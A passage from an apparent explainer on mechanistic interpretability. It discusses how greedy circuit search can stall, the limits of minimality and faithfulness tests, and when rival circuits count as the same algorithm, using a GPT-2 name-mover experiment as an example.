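A search that removes one part at a time, as ACDC does, can get stuck at the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone makes this circuit unfaithful, but removing both leaves {v₁}, which is faithful. The search can't get stuck this way if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness tests don't ensure this. In this example, adding v₂ to {v₁} makes it unfaithful.

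Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit with both kinds of robustness still works when one of the excluded parts takes its real value, because it works whatever values those parts take. The proof requires that the permitted replacement values cover the whole range of inputs and that any combination of them is also permitted.

Even the strictest kind of minimality doesn't identify the mechanism. The circuit {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} recovers it by combining x₁ with x₁ xor x₂, and both are exact for every input. Choosing the smaller circuit gives the simpler description, but the full network computes both routes. In the two-pathway example, size gives no basis for choosing between the circuits.

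### Several circuits, one algorithm

One reply is that it may not matter if several circuits are faithful, as long as they express the same algorithm. In the two-pathway example, {A} and {B} both correctly show that the network copies its input. In a more realistic case, Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits had different edges for rare and common words, but the internal signals were interchangeable.

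To use this reply, we need to know when two explanations are equivalent. We could reasonably require them to make the same predictions about every input and intervention that matters for our purpose. By this standard, {A} and {B} are equivalent for someone who only wants to predict the output from the input, but not for someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because each contains only one of the two nodes that must be removed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends first deciding which questions an explanation should answer, then reporting all the explanations that answer them equally well.

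Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. However, researchers can intervene on any part of a network, so they can often find an experiment for which two circuits predict different results. If there were no such experiment, it would be reasonable to choose the more convenient circuit.

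The reply doesn't help when the circuits express different algorithms, as with the two ways of computing XOR. If the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 does count names, it also differs from the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described. One of their experiments helps distinguish the two. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so both names occurred twice and a model that only counted names should have had no clear preference. GPT-2 still ranked "Mary" above "John" on 76.6% of these prompts, which suggests that it does more than count.
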